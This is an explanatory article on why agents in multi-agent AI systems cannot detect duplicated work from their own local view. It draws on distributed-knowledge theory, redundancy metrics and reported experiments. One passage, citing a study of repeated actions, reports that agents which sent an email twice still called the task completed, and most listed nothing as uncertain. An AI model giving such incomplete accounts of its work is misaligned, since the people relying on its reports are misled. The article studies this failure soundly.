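# Limits of self-monitoring for detecting redundancy in multi-agent AI systems

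## Multi-agent systems and the question of who notices duplicated work

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one project, either at the same time or in turn. Developers build such systems to finish sooner or cover more material than a single agent could. A common fault is that two agents do the same job and neither notices. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early case, in which a lead agent split a user's question into parts and started several subagents to search for answers in parallel. At first the lead agent gave short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

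The system in this example ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. To prevent such overlap, the engineers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. But the two overlapping subagents may not have done anything wrong, since each followed its instruction and returned its findings. Subagents in that system could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent waited for the whole batch to finish before continuing, so no agent could have noticed the overlap until both had done the work.

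### What an agent has in front of it

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that uses tools and reads the results in a loop to finish a task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a Gradient Institute report, describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding, which is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. For example, a coding agent starts with a description of a bug. The model writes a request to open a file, the scaffolding opens it and adds the contents to the text so far, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it.

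An agent's context is the text available to it when it decides what to do next. It typically includes standing instructions, the task, and the agent's earlier steps with their results. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a maximum. In Anthropic's 2025 system the limit was 200,000 tokens, and the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory so that the plan wouldn't be lost if the context exceeded that limit.

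Much of a project is invisible to a given agent at any moment. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's state, which persists between runs, from its context, which is what it sees within a single run. A failed experiment can be properly recorded on disk and still have no effect on an agent whose context omits it. An agent's local view is somewhat wider than its context. It includes everything the agent has observed so far, including messages and records that have since dropped out of the context.

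Two agents running on the same model share what the model learned in training, but not what either has read since, because each works from its own separate text. According to Anthropic's current documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a subagent ordinarily starts with a fresh context and does not see the main agent's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. It gets its own standing instructions, a task message that the main agent writes, in most cases the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the state of the code. Sometimes it also gets a list of other agents it can write to. That list gives names, not what each agent is working on, and it leaves out any agent named after the subagent started.

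Developers usually keep agents' contexts separate, although a "fork" inherits the whole conversation of the agent that started it. Separation keeps the main agent's context short, because search results and log files stay in the subagent's context and only a summary comes back. Zhang and colleagues point out that replaying a growing history uses up tokens and can make agents behave worse. Separate contexts help agents focus, but one drawback is that the agents know less about one another.

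### Three ways of arranging agents

What an agent can learn about the other agents in its system depends on how the developer has connected them. Most systems use one of three arrangements or a mixture of them.

The simplest arrangement is isolation. Several agents work on the same task without contact, and a person or program chooses among their results or combines them. Each agent sees only the task and its own work, and only whoever collects the results sees more than one agent's output, at the end. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* that these agents never have to wait, but each must rediscover the same faults, fixes and dead ends. In *TIDE* (2026), a study of agents that look for several unreported problems at once, parallel agents converged on only a couple of distinct problems per case. Removing the duplicates afterwards could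 not recover problems that no agent had found, and asking later agents to look for less obvious problems did not close the gap.

In the second arrangement, the agents are peers that have separate contexts but can all read and write a common list, log or set of files. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents one version, in which teammates can message each other and share a list of tasks marked pending, in progress or completed. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task at the same moment. Mao and colleagues built a fuller version, in which agents claim items from a queue and publish short entries to a common log, with separate entry types for established facts and failed approaches. Every agent can see which agent has claimed each item and whether that agent is still running.

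An agent in such a system sees what its peers have written down, which is much less than what they have done. An entry reading "fix the login error, in progress" does not show that its owner has spent an hour rewriting the code that handles passwords. Records can also be out of date because teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, as Anthropic warns. Records help little when agents choose the same task at the same time, as all three did in the first round of one run in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026).

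The third arrangement has a coordinator, an agent or program that sees the work of several agents and assigns tasks to them. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system was one. Zhang and colleagues separate the roles unusually sharply. Their coordinator, the Advisor, receives the best solution so far and a summary of recent attempts across all lines of search. Each Worker receives its assignment, its own current solution and the result of its last trial. It cannot open another Worker's files, and it learns about other lines of search only through the Advisor's next assignment. Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describes a similar division at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Hundreds of agents worked on one project. Planners created the tasks, and workers completed them without regard to one another.

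The coordinator sees more of the work than any other agent in these systems, but usually only in summaries. The Advisor does not read the full record of experiments, and a Claude Code main agent does not ordinarily see its subagents' intermediate searches. If the coordinator learns of an overlap only from two finished reports, it is too late to save the duplicated effort. On one programming task that Mao and colleagues examined, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents.

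Real products can combine these designs. A Claude Code team, for example, has both a lead and a shared task list. So for any particular system, it is useful to ask which text reaches which agent, and when.

### Three questions that look like one

People who ask whether agents can monitor themselves may be asking whether an agent can tell that its work duplicates another agent's, whether it can tell that its work is wrong, or whether it can report what is happening inside the model as it produces an answer.

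If one of the two subagents that investigated supply chains in 2025 had verified every figure in its report against the original source, the report would have been correct. It would still have duplicated the other subagent's report, because the subagent couldn't see the other's context. With a complete and current list of what every other agent was doing, it could have spotted the overlap at once and changed course, but the list would not have helped it notice that it had misread a table.

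Introspection would be another separate ability. Even if a subagent could report exactly how confident it was and which considerations had influenced it, its findings could still be wrong, and the report would contain no information about what other agents were doing. An agent can also find a bug by running a test without any insight into its underlying model, just as a programmer can without knowing how their brain produced the bug.

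These problems need different remedies. An agent that lacks information about other agents needs that information, however carefully it checks its own work. An agent that checks badly needs better tests or a better checker. If a model's reports about its internal states are unreliable, a shared task list or test suite will not make them reliable, and someone has to compare the reports with measurements of the model itself.

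Self-monitoring here means anything an agent does from its own local view to check its work, progress or internal states. Examples include rereading a draft, running a test, checking a shared task list for overlaps and stating how confident it is. An independent observer is a person, program or model that checks work it did not do and whose errors are not correlated with the worker's.

A fresh copy of the model that did the work may well make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when the company started 30 agents on the same model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the company told a swarm of agents to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though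 they could talk to each other.

Sitting above the workers does not make a coordinator an independent observer. In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the Advisor and the Workers ran on the same model. In Anthropic's 2025 example, the lead agent's own vague instruction had sent two subagents after the same thing.

### What duplication costs

The most visible cost is the money spent on tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent about four times as many. Some of the extra tokens go to repetition inherent in parallel work. *SquidAgent* (2026) introduces the term "re-exploration cost" for this repetition. An agent working alone learns a project's conventions once and reuses them, while parallel workers must each learn them separately.

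In a recent study, Mao and colleagues ran coding agents on ten long tasks in a live computer terminal, with and without a sentence telling them to use subagents. With OpenAI's Codex and the model GPT-6 Astra, adding the sentence left accuracy at 71.67% and made the work 1.34 times faster, but raised the cost per task from $9.01 to $25.80. With Claude Code and Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the cost from $20.31 to $30.88, while accuracy fell slightly and the tasks took longer. The researchers found subagents repeating parts of the same investigation, but duplication does not explain all of these differences, because main agents also added further rounds of testing and review.

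Duplicated work also wastes time, sometimes nearly all the time that the extra agents were supposed to save. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler. The agents claimed tasks by writing small files to a shared folder, which worked while there were many separate faults to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents did not help. They made progress together again only after Carlini changed the test so that different agents met different bugs.

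Misplaced confidence is harder to measure and probably the most serious of these problems. It arises partly because an agent's final report may give no hint that anything happened twice, so a person reading it has no reason to look further. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live? (2026)* examines a simpler case than two agents duplicating each other's work: a single agent repeating its own action, such as sending an email again after an unclear error message. The models tested included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Among 1,279 runs with at least one such duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

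In a multi-agent system, repetition can also be mistaken for confirmation. Reid and colleagues warn of a false consensus, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them separately. If the two subagents of 2025 had both relied on the same faulty article, the lead agent would have received two matching reports and could easily have taken the second as support for the first. A second report can provide real support, and developers repeat work on purpose to catch errors. Whether a repetition is redundant depends on what it adds to everything else the project has. But a coordinator may not be able to tell from two matching summaries whether they rest on two sources or one.

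## What makes work redundant

A piece of work is redundant if it adds nothing to the project's result, given everything else the project has. Redundancy therefore depends on the project's goal and its other work, so no one can detect it by looking at the piece alone. Suppose an agent writes two pages on the chip shortage of 2021. The project needs them if no other agent has covered 2021. If another agent has already filed the same two pages, the project can do without them, though they may still be useful if that other agent relied on a bad source.

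An agent duplicates work when it produces what another agent has produced or is producing. This repetition is sometimes useful, and work can be redundant without duplicating anything.

### Kinds of duplicated and redundant work

The simplest case is exact duplication, where two agents produce the same thing for the same purpose, such as the same one-line fix for the same bug. Partial overlap is harder to deal with. If two market reports contain the same section on competitors, but only one covers rents and only the other covers foot traffic, the project can't drop either report. Someone has to edit them to remove the redundant copy of the shared section.

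Superseded work was useful until something replaced it. An agent might write code to read a file format that the project abandons a day later. No other agent wrote the same code, but the finished project doesn't need it. The effort wasn't necessarily wasted, since writing the code may have shown that the format was unsuitable. Work can also be both duplicated and superseded, as when Carlini's 16 agents all fixed the same compiler bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

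Useful replication is deliberate repetition that adds evidence or protects against failure. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) presents a rule for how many agents should receive the same request. The system cautiously estimates each agent's chance of success, then multiplies the chances of failure to get the probability that every agent fails. It adds agents until the probability that at least one succeeds reaches a target.

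Suppose each agent succeeds 80% of the time and the target is 95%, so one agent falls short. Two agents both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair reaches 96% and the system stops. A third would raise the figure to 99.2%. All three would do the same job, but for this target the second is necessary and the third is redundant. With a target of 99%, the third would also be necessary.

Li and Du assume that the agents fail independently to keep the calculation tractable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that copies of one model tend to share errors. If two agents always failed on the same requests, the second would add nothing. Li and Du's system also uses every copy's run to update its estimates of speed and reliability, so a copy that doesn't help with the current request can still improve the choice of agents for the next one.

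### Marginal contribution and the two finders

A more exact definition needs a way to value a project. Let S be the set of all pieces of work in the project, and V(S) the value of the result they produce together. The marginal contribution of a piece i is

V(S) − V(S without i).

If the difference is zero, the project would be just as good without that piece, and the piece is redundant given the rest.

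The definition can mislead even in an ordinary case. Suppose agents A and B review the same code and report the same bug. Knowing about the bug is worth 1 to the project, and a second report adds nothing. The value is therefore 1 with either report or both, and 0 with neither. A's marginal contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is B's. Each report is redundant by the definition, but removing both would leave the bug unreported. Dismissing every agent with a score of zero would be a serious mistake, because each score assumes that the other agent stays.

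The totals show that the project has one more report than it needs, but not which report is redundant, because swapping A and B leaves every number the same. Choosing between them requires another fact, for example that B's report arrived an hour later or cost twice as much to produce.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit among the agents. Each agent's share is the value it adds when the agents join the project one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order. Here there are two orders, and in each the first agent to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each agent's share is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Unlike the marginal contributions, the shares add up to the full value of 1.

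This division is fair, but it doesn't show whether any work was redundant. Ten agents get a tenth each whether they all find the same bug worth 1 or each find a different bug worth a tenth. Nine of them could have stayed idle without loss in the first case, but none could have in the second. To detect redundancy, a developer has to check whether some smaller set of the work would have been worth just as much.

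Another approach is to follow the order in which the work was done and count only the later work as redundant. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) does this for a single model's written reasoning. It cuts the reasoning off after a given step, forces the model to answer immediately, and looks for the earliest cut at which the answer is right. Everything after that point counts as redundant for the model. The method gives a definite result, but it requires an answer key, which a live project rarely has. It also counts a final check as waste whenever the answer was already right, even if the model could not have known that without checking.

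Removal tests on running agents are cruder. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared an agent with and without a filter that discourages actions similar in meaning to earlier ones. The filter cut the average number of tool calls per task from 1.56 to 1.40 and the tokens from about 1,294 to 1,157. Answer quality barely changed, at 0.237 against 0.236 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the reference answer. The researchers infer that many of the removed calls were low-value repetitions.

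That seems plausible, though the average could also stay the same if some removals helped and others hurt. The number of calls that the study classed as redundant barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43 per task, so the filter seems to have removed mostly other calls. It also saved no time, because searches in this setting were local and fast, and comparing meanings took longer than repeating them would have.

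### A second proof, a repeated experiment and two similar programs

The definition also works in harder cases, provided that someone states the goal. Suppose two agents prove the same theorem by different methods, and a proof-checking program has already accepted one of the proofs. The other proof adds almost no certainty that the theorem is true, but it may contain a technique that works on other problems, or an explicit construction where the accepted proof shows only that a solution exists. The second proof is therefore redundant if the goal is only to find out whether the theorem is true, but probably not if the goal is to build on it.

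Whether a repeated experiment is redundant depends on what changed between the runs. An agent that reruns a simulation with the same code, data and random seed should get the same number, and learns only that the software runs consistently. If it draws a new sample, it has new evidence, even if the result and the wording of the report are identical. Agents don't always agree on which of these has happened. In a case from Zhang and colleagues' study of stateless agents, two agents submitted the same change and got the same score, but one recorded a duplicate and the other recorded an independent confirmation, a label that is correct only if the second submission could have scored differently.

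Two agents may write functions that share no line of text and yet do the same thing. Comparing the text won't reveal this, and no other method can detect it in every case. The equivalence of arbitrary programs is undecidable, meaning that no tool can take any two programs and always decide whether they give the same output on every input. If such a tool existed, we could take any program P and any input x, and use the tool to compare a program that runs P on x and then prints 1 with a program that just prints 1. These two behave alike exactly when P eventually stops on x, so the tool would decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

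The result rules out a method that works on all pairs of programs, but people and software can still prove that many particular pairs are equivalent. When there are few possible inputs and both programs are sure to stop, trying every input is enough. Most real code has far too many possible inputs for this, so developers test a sample. For example, two functions that each take a pair of 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

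A single input that produces different outputs proves that two programs differ, but matching outputs, however many, don't show that the programs agree on untested inputs. Suppose one agent writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, while another implements the full calendar rule, which skips most century years. The functions agree on every year from 1901 to 2099 but disagree on 2100, so a test suite of recent dates would not reveal the difference.

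Whether one of these functions is redundant depends on what it is used for. Either will do for software that schedules next month's deliveries, but software that calculates the end of a 99-year lease needs the full rule. Even programs that agree on every input can both be worth keeping, for example if one is fast and the other is simple enough to serve as a check on it.

### Repetition by one agent and duplication between agents

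An agent that opens the same file twice could in principle notice the repetition, because both readings are in its own history. If two agents open the file once each, the project still spends resources on two readings, but neither agent's history contains a repetition.

*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repeated file read in a study of multi-agent systems for software engineering. A repeated read counts as same-agent overlap if the same run of a subagent had already read that part of the file, and as cross-agent overlap if a different run had. Two runs of the same role count as different agents because each run has its own reading history. A repeated read also adds text beyond the read itself, since a subagent tends to quote or paraphrase the passage again in its reply to the coordinator.

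Both multi-agent systems in the study, BOAD and HyperAgent, often reread files within a single run, and HyperAgent also did so across runs of the same role. A lack of information about other agents cannot explain the rereading within runs, because these agents had already seen the material they fetched again.

*CARE-PO* (2026) uses a judge model to check an agent's tool calls one at a time and label a call redundant if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. Redundant calls include those that return nothing new and relevant to the task, and those that closely match an earlier call in tool, arguments and result. Requiring the result to match is sensible, because an agent that reruns its tests after an edit and gets a new failure has learned something. But a repeated call can be useful even when its result matches. An agent that edits the code, reruns the tests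 and sees the same "all passed" message has learned that the edit broke nothing the tests cover, although the two calls look exactly alike.

Step repetition, in which an agent needlessly redoes a completed step, was the most common of the 14 kinds of failure in MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. It made up 15.7% of the failures in more than 1,600 runs from seven systems, which a language model labelled. Expert annotators had sorted the failures in 150 run records into the 14 kinds, and they agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 15.7% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how much of their work agents repeated or how many runs contained a repetition.

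MAST's step repetition category also does not measure how often separate agents do the same job. In the systems behind MAST, agents share a coordinator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition requires such a shared process and does not arise when each agent holds its own context. Two isolated agents can still perform the same step, but the category doesn't apply because neither is repeating anything in its own history.

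Step repetition is also a poor sign that a run is going badly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, the step repetition label appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. The researchers suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. If so, training agents never to repeat a step might make them worse.

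### Measuring duplication across agents

Measurements of duplication between agents mostly rely on resemblance, because it is much easier to compare two outputs than to find out what a project would have been worth without one of them. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *D3MAS*, report an average duplication rate of 47.3% across the communications of agents that answer questions together. They distinguish three kinds of redundancy:

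- Memory redundancy is the percentage of retrieved items that more than one agent retrieved.
- Reasoning redundancy counts steps of inference that are close in meaning. A program turns each step into a list of numbers, and two steps count as similar if the cosine of the angle between their lists is above 0.85.
- Task redundancy is the percentage of subtasks that overlap between agents.

The comparison used two sets of test questions, with four to eight agents per question, and the main experiments ran on GPT-4, a very old model. So the 47.3% figure is not a guide to how much current agents duplicate work. The definitions matter more for this section, and each would misclassify some ordinary cases.

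If one agent retrieves an annual report for the revenue and another retrieves it for the directors' names, the memory measure counts the report as redundant, even though the agents needed different information. If the agents instead retrieve two news articles that both copy one press release, the measure counts no redundancy, although the second article adds no evidence. The reasoning measure depends on a similarity threshold, and similarity of meaning only roughly indicates what a step contributes. "The valve was open" and "the valve was not open" are likely to get a high similarity score, but if two agents reach those conclusions, the project needs both. Two correct derivations by different routes may get a low score even when the project has no use for the second. Adding the three rates into one total, as the paper's comparison does, also counts a document fetched twice the same as a whole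 subtask done twice.

Zhang, You and colleagues designed a system that makes agents' subtasks, inferences and retrieved facts visible in one shared structure. It reduced measured redundancy by 46% on average and answered more questions correctly than the systems they compared it with. The gain in accuracy may not come from the drop in repetition, because the design also changed how the agents divided the problem and reused one another's conclusions. When the researchers corrupted between 10% and 30% of the stored facts and made agents fail at random, their system was still 80% accurate, while the others fell to 45%. They attribute this partly to redundant pathways for information, which would worsen the system's score on a measure that treats all overlap as waste.

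Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, used a judge's score instead. An allocator agent received a request for a market-research report on a new coffee shop and divided the work among three workers. It could leave a worker idle and had instructions not to assign overlapping tasks. The request came in three increasingly vague versions, and the workers also saw it in half of the trials. Each combination had three runs, for a total of 18 trials. GPT-5 read the whole exchange and scored the redundancy from 1 to 10, with 1–3 counting as low, 4–6 as medium and 7–10 as high.

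All 18 trials had some redundancy. Scores were higher when the workers could see the user's request, which gave each worker a fuller picture of the goal but no information about what the others were doing. Some of the highest scores came from the moderately vague request, which the researchers thought needed only two workers. The allocator gave work to a third anyway and created overlapping subtasks. When the workers also saw that request, the three runs scored 6, 7 and 8. With only three runs per combination, the exact ranking is uncertain.

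The score doesn't quite measure the failure that Huang and colleagues define. By their definition, roles are badly allocated if a necessary role is missing or a different allocation would have produced a better result. Like marginal contribution, this definition compares results, whereas the judge looked for redundant or unnecessary work based on similarity in meaning. Suppose one worker estimates demand from foot traffic and another from the sales of nearby cafés, and they arrive at similar figures. The similarity would tend to raise the score, but the agreement is useful because it comes from different data. Three sections that each mention the shop's address and intended customers also overlap, but the repetition may help the reader. A judge asked to look for overlap among three texts about one coffee shop will nearly always find some, so it is hard to know how much waste there was in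 the trials with low scores.

Measuring marginal contribution directly would avoid these errors, but it requires many evaluations and repeated runs. For ten finished pieces of work, a developer has to evaluate the project 11 times, once with everything and once without each piece. As the example of the two finders shows, that isn't enough to tell which pieces can be removed together. Checking every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 evaluations, and with 20 pieces it takes more than a million. Deleting a finished piece also leaves in place whatever other agents did after reading it. To find out what they would have done without it, the developer would have to run the project again several times, because agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice.

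## Why one agent's view cannot settle whether its work is duplicated

Suppose two agents, A and B, work on the same software project without any contact. A's instructions tell it to write tests for the login page. In one possible run, B is also writing those tests, and in another, B is updating the documentation. A has received the same instructions, opened the same files and seen the same results in both runs, so its local view is the same in both. Whether A concludes that B is duplicating its work or that it isn't, the conclusion is wrong in one of the runs.

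The argument has three premises:

1. What A concludes depends only on its local view.
2. The system has two possible runs in which A's local view is the same.
3. B does A's task in one of these runs and something else in the other.

A therefore reaches the same conclusion in both runs, and any definite conclusion is wrong in one of them. A can avoid the error by answering that it can't tell, but that leaves the question open.

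The first premise needs a small correction for language models. They usually generate text partly at random, so the same view can lead to different answers, but the odds of each answer are the same in both runs. If A answers "duplicated" 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time when B is writing the tests and 30% of the time when B is updating the documentation. Changing the odds raises one figure and lowers the other by the same amount.

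The argument holds however capable A is, because a better model may infer more from the same view but still cannot distinguish two runs that look identical. Developers can do more about the second premise. If B tells A that it is working on the documentation, and agents' messages are reliable, A can rule out a run in which B is writing the tests. A then knows whether its work is duplicated, but not whether it is redundant.

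### Knowledge as what holds in every run an agent cannot rule out

Computer scientists worked out a mathematical version of this argument in the 1980s, for ordinary programs running on separate machines. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, consider processes that communicate only by sending and receiving messages. A computation is a record of everything that has happened in the system so far. Two computations x and y are isomorphic with respect to a process P, written x [P] y, if P's own part of the record is the same in both. The definition of knowledge is then:

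P knows b at x if b is true at every computation y for which x [P] y.

In the technical sense used here, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every computation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. This doesn't imply that the agent is aware of anything. Agent A doesn't know whether another agent is writing the login tests, because another agent is writing them in some of those computations but not in others.

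Chandy and Misra prove that if a fact depends only on what other processes do, a process P can learn it only by receiving a message. P cannot learn it by sending messages or by taking internal steps, which for an agent include rereading a draft, testing its own code and reasoning for longer. Agents often find out about one another by opening a shared file, but the result still applies if we treat the file store as another process and each reading as a message from it.

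Under this definition, P knows everything that follows from its history, whether or not it has worked it out. If A has read a log that names B's task, A knows in this sense what B is doing, but it may overlook the entry and duplicate the work. Longer reasoning could help A notice the entry. The definition therefore sets an upper limit on what an agent can establish, and actual agents may fall well short of it.

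Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a more flexible definition of a processor's view, which can be any function of its history. The history contains the processor's initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and any clock readings and random coin tosses. Because a view may leave out parts of the history, the definition suits language-model agents, whose context often omits earlier material. If two histories differ only in a message that has dropped out of agent A's context, A can't tell them apart from its context alone, although it once could.

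With clocks, an agent can learn something from another agent's silence. Suppose every agent must announce its task within a minute of starting, and announcements always arrive at once. If A has heard nothing from B after a minute, A knows that B had not started a task when that minute began. Chandy and Misra leave time out of their model, and they show that without time limits no process can detect that another has failed, because a silent process may have crashed or may just be slow.

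Halpern and Moses also define distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if an agent with all the members' views combined would know it. When A and B are both writing login tests, A's view shows that A is writing them and B's view shows that B is. Neither agent knows about the duplication, but the pair has distributed knowledge of it. Halpern and Moses give the similar example of deadlock, in which programs are stuck waiting for one another. A system can have distributed knowledge of a deadlock before any single processor knows about it. To detect the duplication, someone has to combine the relevant parts of the two views, and a coordinator that receives only summaries may not get those parts.

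These definitions predate language models by decades, but researchers still make the same basic assumption about agents. Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026), in *DecArena*, model a network of language-model agents in which each agent chooses its next action based on its own history and any memory saved from earlier tasks. An agent can exchange messages only with its immediate neighbours. Only the agent that receives a request sees the whole task at the start, and the others learn of it through messages. No agent in such a network could know what a distant agent is doing unless the agents between them had relayed that information.

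### Estimating the chance of duplication

Although A can't be certain, it may be able to make a good estimate. Suppose k agents each choose one task independently, and each chooses task j with probability p_j. If A has chosen task j, the probability that none of the other k − 1 agents has chosen it is (1 − p_j)^(k−1). With ten agents choosing uniformly at random among 20 tasks, this is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. A can therefore estimate a 37% chance that another agent is doing its task, without seeing any of the others' work.

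The same reasoning shows how much the whole group covers. The probability that no agent chooses task j is (1 − p_j)^k, so the expected number of distinct tasks is

the sum over all tasks j of 1 − (1 − p_j)^k.

If ten agents each pick one of 20 tasks independently and at random, the expected number of different tasks picked is 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8.0. On average, then, two of the ten agents add no new task.

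If one task attracts 60% of the choices and the other 19 share the rest evenly, at least one of the ten agents will almost certainly choose the popular task (the probability is 1 − 0.4¹⁰). Each other task has about a 2.1% chance of being chosen by any given agent and a 19% chance of being chosen by at least one of the ten. On average, the group covers about 3.6 of these 19 tasks, or about 4.6 tasks including the popular one, so more than half of the agents add nothing new. If the popular task attracted 30% of the choices instead, the group would cover about 6.9 tasks.

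An individual agent can be more confident in its estimate in the lopsided case, even though the group does worse. An agent that has chosen the popular task can be more than 99.9% sure that another agent has chosen it too, and an agent on any other task has an 83% chance of being alone. But an agent can make these estimates only if it knows how likely each task is to be chosen, and it can learn very little about that from its own single choice.

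If agents cannot communicate and all use the same probabilities to choose tasks, they cover the most tasks on average when every task is equally likely to be chosen. Each increase in a task's probability adds less coverage than the last, so shifting some probability from a more likely task to a less likely one always raises the expected total. Ten such agents choosing independently among 20 tasks can therefore cover at most 8.0 of them on average.

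If B reliably reports to A that it has taken task 7, A can rule out every run in which B took a different task. A shared record can let A do the same, if A reads it before doing the work.

### Evidence that agents choose alike

Real agents can choose unevenly, as two examples from Anthropic's August 2026 post on multi-agent systems show. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. That is 60%, the same share as in the lopsided example above. In the other, a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on what to write about.

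The agents also made the same strategic choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

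Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance". Agents differ only in their model, scaffolding and context, so those that share all three tend to act alike even when they have a huge range of options. This plausible explanation suggests that agents starting a project together from one prompt are at particular risk of duplicating work.

The examples are weaker evidence about how often this happens. A shared branch name doesn't show that 18 agents wrote the same code, though "mvp" usually stands for "minimum viable product" and so hints at a common starting point. That experiment was also close to the worst case, because the agents all ran on one model and started at the same time. Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't measure the rate across typical projects, and its view that people would vary much more is a judgement. It expects agents in real use to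 differ more than these did, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to the probabilities in other projects, but the examples do suggest that it is optimistic to assume agents choose evenly among their options.

### Can identical agents predict each other?

One objection is that an agent can infer duplication from its similarity to another agent. If A knows that B runs on the same model with the same instructions, it can consider what it would do in B's place and conclude that B has chosen the same task.

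In the extreme case, where B makes the same choice as A in every possible run, A does know that its work is duplicated, because there is no run in which B does something else. The second and third premises of the original argument then can't both be true. But A can't use this knowledge to divide the work. Suppose both agents are deterministic, meaning that the same view always produces the same action. A predicts that B will take the first task on the list, so A moves to the second. B has the same view and follows the same rule, so it also moves to the second.

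Further reasoning doesn't help. Both agents start with the same view and take the same action. If the environment responds to both in the same way, their views stay the same after every step. Both agents may be certain that they are duplicating each other's work and still have no way to stop.

In practice, agents soon diverge because they choose some words at random or read different files. They can then do different things, but agent A also has to predict what another agent will do without seeing its context. That prediction is again only an estimate, so the original argument still applies.

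Identical agents need some difference between them before they can divide work. Computer scientists call introducing such a difference symmetry breaking, and one method is random choice. If two agents each toss a coin to choose between two tasks, they choose the same task half the time. If they can detect a clash and toss again, the chance that they still clash after five tosses each is 1 in 32. Without that feedback, the chance of a clash stays at one half.

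The randomness in a language model's output is often not enough to spread agents evenly across the options, because some options can be far more likely than others. A developer can get a more even spread by having an ordinary program draw a random number for each agent and put it in that agent's instructions.

The other method is to number the agents, which requires their instructions to differ by only one character. If A is told "you are agent 1" and B is told "you are agent 2", the rule "start with the task that has your number" sends them to different tasks, even if they are otherwise identical and deterministic. With 20 tasks available, ten numbered agents start on ten different tasks, while ten agents choosing uniformly at random start on an average of 8.0.

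### Preventing duplication without detecting it

Numbering the agents and fixing the division of tasks prevents duplication, so no agent has to detect it. If agent 1 has tasks 1 and 11, agent 2 has tasks 2 and 12, and so on, then no permitted run has two agents on the same task. In the formal sense, each agent therefore knows that its work is not duplicated. This knowledge comes from the rules the developer set before the agents started, not from self-monitoring. An agent can even follow its assignment without any information that other agents exist.

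Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities offers a rough comparison between a fixed division of work and active coordination. In one arrangement, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million. About half of the 266 were outside the core code to which the independent agents had been limited. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, so the fixed division also kept agents away from code that contained many vulnerabilities.

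A fixed division fails if the agents disagree about what they are dividing. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, point out that one extra item in one agent's list can be enough. Suppose agent 1 takes the odd-numbered tasks and agent 2 the even-numbered ones, but agent 2's list has an extra entry at the top, which moves every other task down one place. Agent 2's even-numbered entries are now the original tasks 1, 3, 5 and so on, so it duplicates everything agent 1 does, and neither agent does tasks 2, 4 or 6. Both agents have followed their instructions, and neither has seen anything unusual.

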